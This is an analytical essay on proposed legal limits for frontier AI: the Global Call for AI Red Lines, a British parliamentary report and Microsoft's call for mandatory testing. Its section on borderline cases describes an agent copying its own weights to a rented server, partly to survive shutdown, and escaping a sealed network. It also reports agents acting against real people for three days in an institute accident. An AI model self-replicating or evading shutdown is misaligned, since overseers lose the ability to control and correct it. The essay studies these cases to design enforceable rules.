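Governments could also prohibit the most dangerous kinds of AI without waiting for better tests or monitoring equipment. Since 2025, a group of scientists and former politicians, a committee of British MPs and Microsoft have asked for firmer limits, or for a prompt decision on what they should be. Their proposals are clearer than most existing policies about who should decide, but the limits they offer as examples often contain vague words such as "significant" or "appropriate".

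### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

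More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. People who build frontier AI have also signed, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as have legislators who wrote laws about it, such as Scott Wiener in California and Brando Benifei in the European Parliament. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which made the Seoul pledges under its old name, Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

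Signing commits a company to very little, because the organisers don't endorse any particular red line. They leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, and offer ten examples in the meantime. Seven of them appear here in shortened form:

| Subject | What the example would prohibit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Giving an AI system launch authority or "critical" command decisions | Which decisions are critical |
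| Impersonation | AI that deceives users into thinking it is human | Very little |
| Persuasion | Using AI that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations | How to compare it with experts |
| Cyberattack | "Uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | What counts as control |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that "facilitates" their development | How much help counts |
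| Self-replication | AI capable of copying or "significantly" improving itself without explicit human authorisation | Capability, significance and authorisation |
| Termination | AI that people cannot stop "immediately" if they lose meaningful control of it | How fast, and who must be able to stop it |

A tester could already check the rule on impersonation by asking a chatbot a thousand times whether it is human. The rule on weapons of mass destruction is vaguer than the company thresholds it would replace, because even a good chemistry tutor "facilitates" weapons development to some degree.

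The organisers argue that company safety frameworks have begun to put red lines into practice. They quote OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model with critical cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI declared its Astra model Critical in September 2026, it strengthened the safeguards and released the model. That may have been reasonable, but a rule that lets a company cross a line once it has taken precautions is weaker than a prohibition "under any circumstances".

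The organisers also suggested that countries endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva define them more fully in July. By December, a UN resolution or a statement by willing countries would invite or launch negotiations. Even on this schedule, governments would only have been starting to negotiate at the end of 2026, and the red lines would still have been far from taking effect.

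The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. By mid-2026 the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six subjects came up at every workshop, including weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. This shows agreement on what to worry about, but governments had largely reached that agreement at Seoul two years earlier. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still proposing "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", according to a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

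### The British MPs' first gap

Liam Byrne, who published the transcript, chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which opened a long inquiry into AI in October 2026. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had made them leave, and representatives of four AI companies answered straight afterwards (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in how the UK deals with frontier AI.

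The first gap they list is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Most of the others concern powers and procedures, such as access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop a release, which depend heavily on those definitions. An official who can stop a release has to know how much risk justifies stopping it, and a developer who must prove that a model is safe has to know how safe it needs to be.

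The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. No one in Britain currently has that responsibility. The AI Security Institute tests models but isn't a regulator, and the MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If the institute considered a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway.

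The institute also has no guarantee of access to new models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a legal clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a law would do much to solve the access problem, but without a definition of acceptable risk, inspectors would have no limit to compare test results with.

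The MPs recommend combining five approaches: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. They want the government to publish a strategy explaining how these fit together. The duty can't mean preventing all harm, because any product that millions of people use will hurt somebody. If Parliament created the duty before defining acceptable harm, judges would have to define it case by case, probably after something had gone wrong.

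Burnham responded with four principles: humans should control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and AI should serve good ends. Byrne told him that they echoed much of the committee's report. They do, but none of them deals with the first gap, which is how much risk is acceptable. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Better evaluations would only partly resolve this political disagreement.

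### Why experts cannot choose the limit alone

Scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special knowledge of how likely a disaster the public should put up with. An economist might hope to calculate the answer by comparing costs with benefits. The MPs quote an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British economic output. When British officials decide which road improvements to pay for, they value preventing one death at very roughly £2 million. On those figures, AI would be worth having as long as it killed fewer than

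£38 billion ÷ £2 million = 19,000 people a year

That figure is about twelve times the number of people who die on British roads in a year. Hardly any minister would defend it, even though the arithmetic is correct. One objection is factual, since much of the £38 billion would come from ordinary AI that poses no risk of catastrophe. The others concern values. The people who died might not be the people who got richer, they would not have agreed to the risk, and most people think that losing a whole town at once is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Someone has to decide how much weight those objections deserve, and in a democracy voters should be able to remove whoever decides.

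Britain faced a similar choice over nuclear power. In 1987 the head of a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992. Engineers estimated the risks, but the public could read and dispute the limits.

There are two reasons to doubt that Parliament could do the same for AI. One is that no minister wants to announce that a 1 in 100,000 chance of mass death is acceptable, so a government will be tempted to promise "safe" AI without giving a number. The other is that, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models, outside British jurisdiction. If one of those models helped somebody start a pandemic, British people would die from a risk that Parliament had never accepted.

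An international agreement would address the second problem, and the committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. The UK will hold the G20 presidency that year, and the group includes both the United States and China. But voters have much less influence over a treaty than over a national law, so the case for political accountability is weaker for an international limit, even though that kind of limit would do the most good.

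### Microsoft's request for mandatory testing

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft joined the calls for legislation with a paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that disclosure rules were not enough and that the United States should require safety testing of the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026). He described an AI race that "is being run without rules" (Giella, *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, 2026).

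Microsoft wants governments to test "frontier-defining" models before release and to set the safety standards for those tests. It also wants legislators to prepare a series of powers in advance. Officials would first ask for information, more testing or stronger safeguards, and could eventually restrict a developer's access to computing power. They could also halt a release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that Microsoft wants Congress to pass the law in the first half of 2027.

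The company is more hesitant about outright bans. A section heading in its paper refers to placing legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but in the executive summary the company asks only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put them off limits. For AI that does AI research, it proposes "graduated boundaries" that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase, but it doesn't specify where any boundary should be. The most concrete ban, which both Constantin and Mills report, would bar private companies from having AI built to break encryption.

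Microsoft has a stake in these proposals because it develops its own models, rents computing power to other developers and has invested heavily in OpenAI. A rule for frontier-defining models would apply first to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are the strongest, and to Microsoft's own models only if they caught up. Mills reports that the plan exempts smaller models and those with published weights. But Microsoft also wants cloud providers to verify who is buying large amounts of computing power, which would burden its own business. The proposals look fairly convenient for Microsoft, but that doesn't make mandatory testing a bad idea. An outsider could easily tell whether a government had tested a model before its release.

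Many people in the industry also want outside rules. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from 2026, one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. All four treat independent oversight as essential, and three call for shared standards. But the organisers worked separately, few people signed more than one letter, and the priorities differ. These groups will find it harder to agree on what a standard should contain than on the need for one.

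### Three limits and their borderline cases

The ban on self-replication sounds as clear as any of these proposals. The organisers of the red lines campaign trace it to a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, who issued the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose a small company tells an AI agent, based on a model with published weights, to keep a website running cheaply and gives it the password to the company's cloud account.

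| What the agent does | Has it copied itself? | Did a human authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts 20 more sessions of the same model on a busy night | Arguably, although the weights stay where they are | Yes, if "keep the website running" is enough |
| Rents a second server and installs its own weights there as a backup | Yes | The company gave it the password but never mentioned copying |
| Trains a smaller model on its own answers | Not exactly, but the new model behaves much like it | The company asked only for lower costs |

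The backup server is the hardest case because it is both ordinary maintenance and what an agent would do to survive being switched off. A rule that accepts the password as authorisation allows both, while requiring explicit permission bans the maintenance too.

The proposed ban also covers any system capable of copying itself, even if it never does. That ability depends on an agent's permissions and surroundings as well as its intelligence. Copying published weights to another server takes a few commands, so almost any competent agent with open weights, internet access and some money would be illegal. A much stronger model might be legal because its developer keeps the weights secure.

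A workable rule might bar agents from starting a copy of a model unless a named person has approved the number of copies and the machines they run on. An inspector could compare the approvals with the copies running on each machine, and the 51st copy under an approval for 50 would be a violation. However, an escaped agent would not appear in the company's records, so the rule would also need a test, such as giving the model 100 chances to move its weights out of a sealed practice network, and a limit on how many attempts may succeed.

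The example on termination would ban AI that people cannot stop immediately after losing control of it. During the AI Security Institute's accident in July 2026, agents acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed, and staff then contained them within about an hour. People could disagree about whether an hour is "immediate" and whether to count from the alarm or from the first harmful act. A legislator could settle both questions by, for instance, requiring developers to stop every agent within ten minutes of an alarm and to prove in unannounced drills that they can. Microsoft proposes something similar for high-consequence AI, a tested "safety brake" controlled from outside the system. Neither rule would have helped during the first three days of the accident, because no alarm had sounded.

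Models with published weights pose a bigger problem, because their developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Read literally, the termination example would prohibit publishing the weights of any model powerful enough to escape control. Z.ai signed the call even though it publishes the weights of many of its models. The British MPs want stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and Microsoft's plan reportedly exempts open-weight models. So a company that wanted to publish a powerful model's weights would be banned from doing so, have to add safeguards or be exempt, depending on which proposal became law.

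Microsoft's ban on AI "built to break encryption" depends on the developer's purpose. A researcher might ask a general-purpose model that is very good at mathematics to look for flaws in a new encryption method before banks adopt it. If the model finds one, it can do what the ban is meant to prevent, but it stays legal because nobody built it to break encryption. A ban on the ability itself would also stop the researcher, even though specialists find out whether encryption is secure by trying to break it. A better rule might depend on the target, allowing attacks on methods that nobody uses yet while restricting attacks on those that protect real data.

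### Whether early limits do more harm than good

These cases support a common objection to fixed limits, which is that they shift the argument from safety to definitions. Lawyers would debate what counts as a copy while developers built systems that fell just outside the wording. The other main objection is that early rules entrench bad practice, which is one side of the "evidence dilemma" that worried California's advisers. Within a year, Anthropic decided that its first threshold for self-copying models was too low. A company can correct such a mistake quickly, but governments might have needed years to change the same threshold in a treaty.

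Supporters of red lines reply that governments have set limits in other fields before the science was settled. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, one of the precedents the campaign cites, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had not yet firmly established that those chemicals caused the hole over Antarctica, and the 50% figure was a negotiated compromise. But a limit is much less likely to entrench a mistake if it comes with a date for revising it. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 its members replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

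The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one way to handle definitions. It prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it separately lists chemicals for inspectors to track. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the general ban covered it even though it was not on the lists. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad ban on uncontrolled self-replication with a list of tests that experts update. However, the broad ban on chemical weapons depends on human intent, and it is hard to establish what an AI agent intended when it made a backup.

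One of the campaign's precedents, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, is not encouraging. It is non-binding and condemns cloning only insofar as it is incompatible with human dignity. The drafters used this vague wording to avoid arguing about definitions, and governments that wanted to allow cloning for medical research could decide for themselves that it was compatible.

Another reply is that a limit can create demand for the technology needed to meet it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, which no manufacturer knew how to do. Regulators had to postpone the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Something similar might happen with AI verification tools, since companies such as Amodo are waiting for governments to choose rules.

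The comparison is limited because regulators in 1970 could already measure exhaust emissions, and governments could already count chemical production when they agreed to halve it. Nobody can yet measure whether a model's goals are safe, and a law that required such a test by 2028 might only produce tests that companies could pass without showing this. Early limits are less risky for things regulators can already count, such as approved copies, minutes to shut an agent down, or days of government testing before a release.
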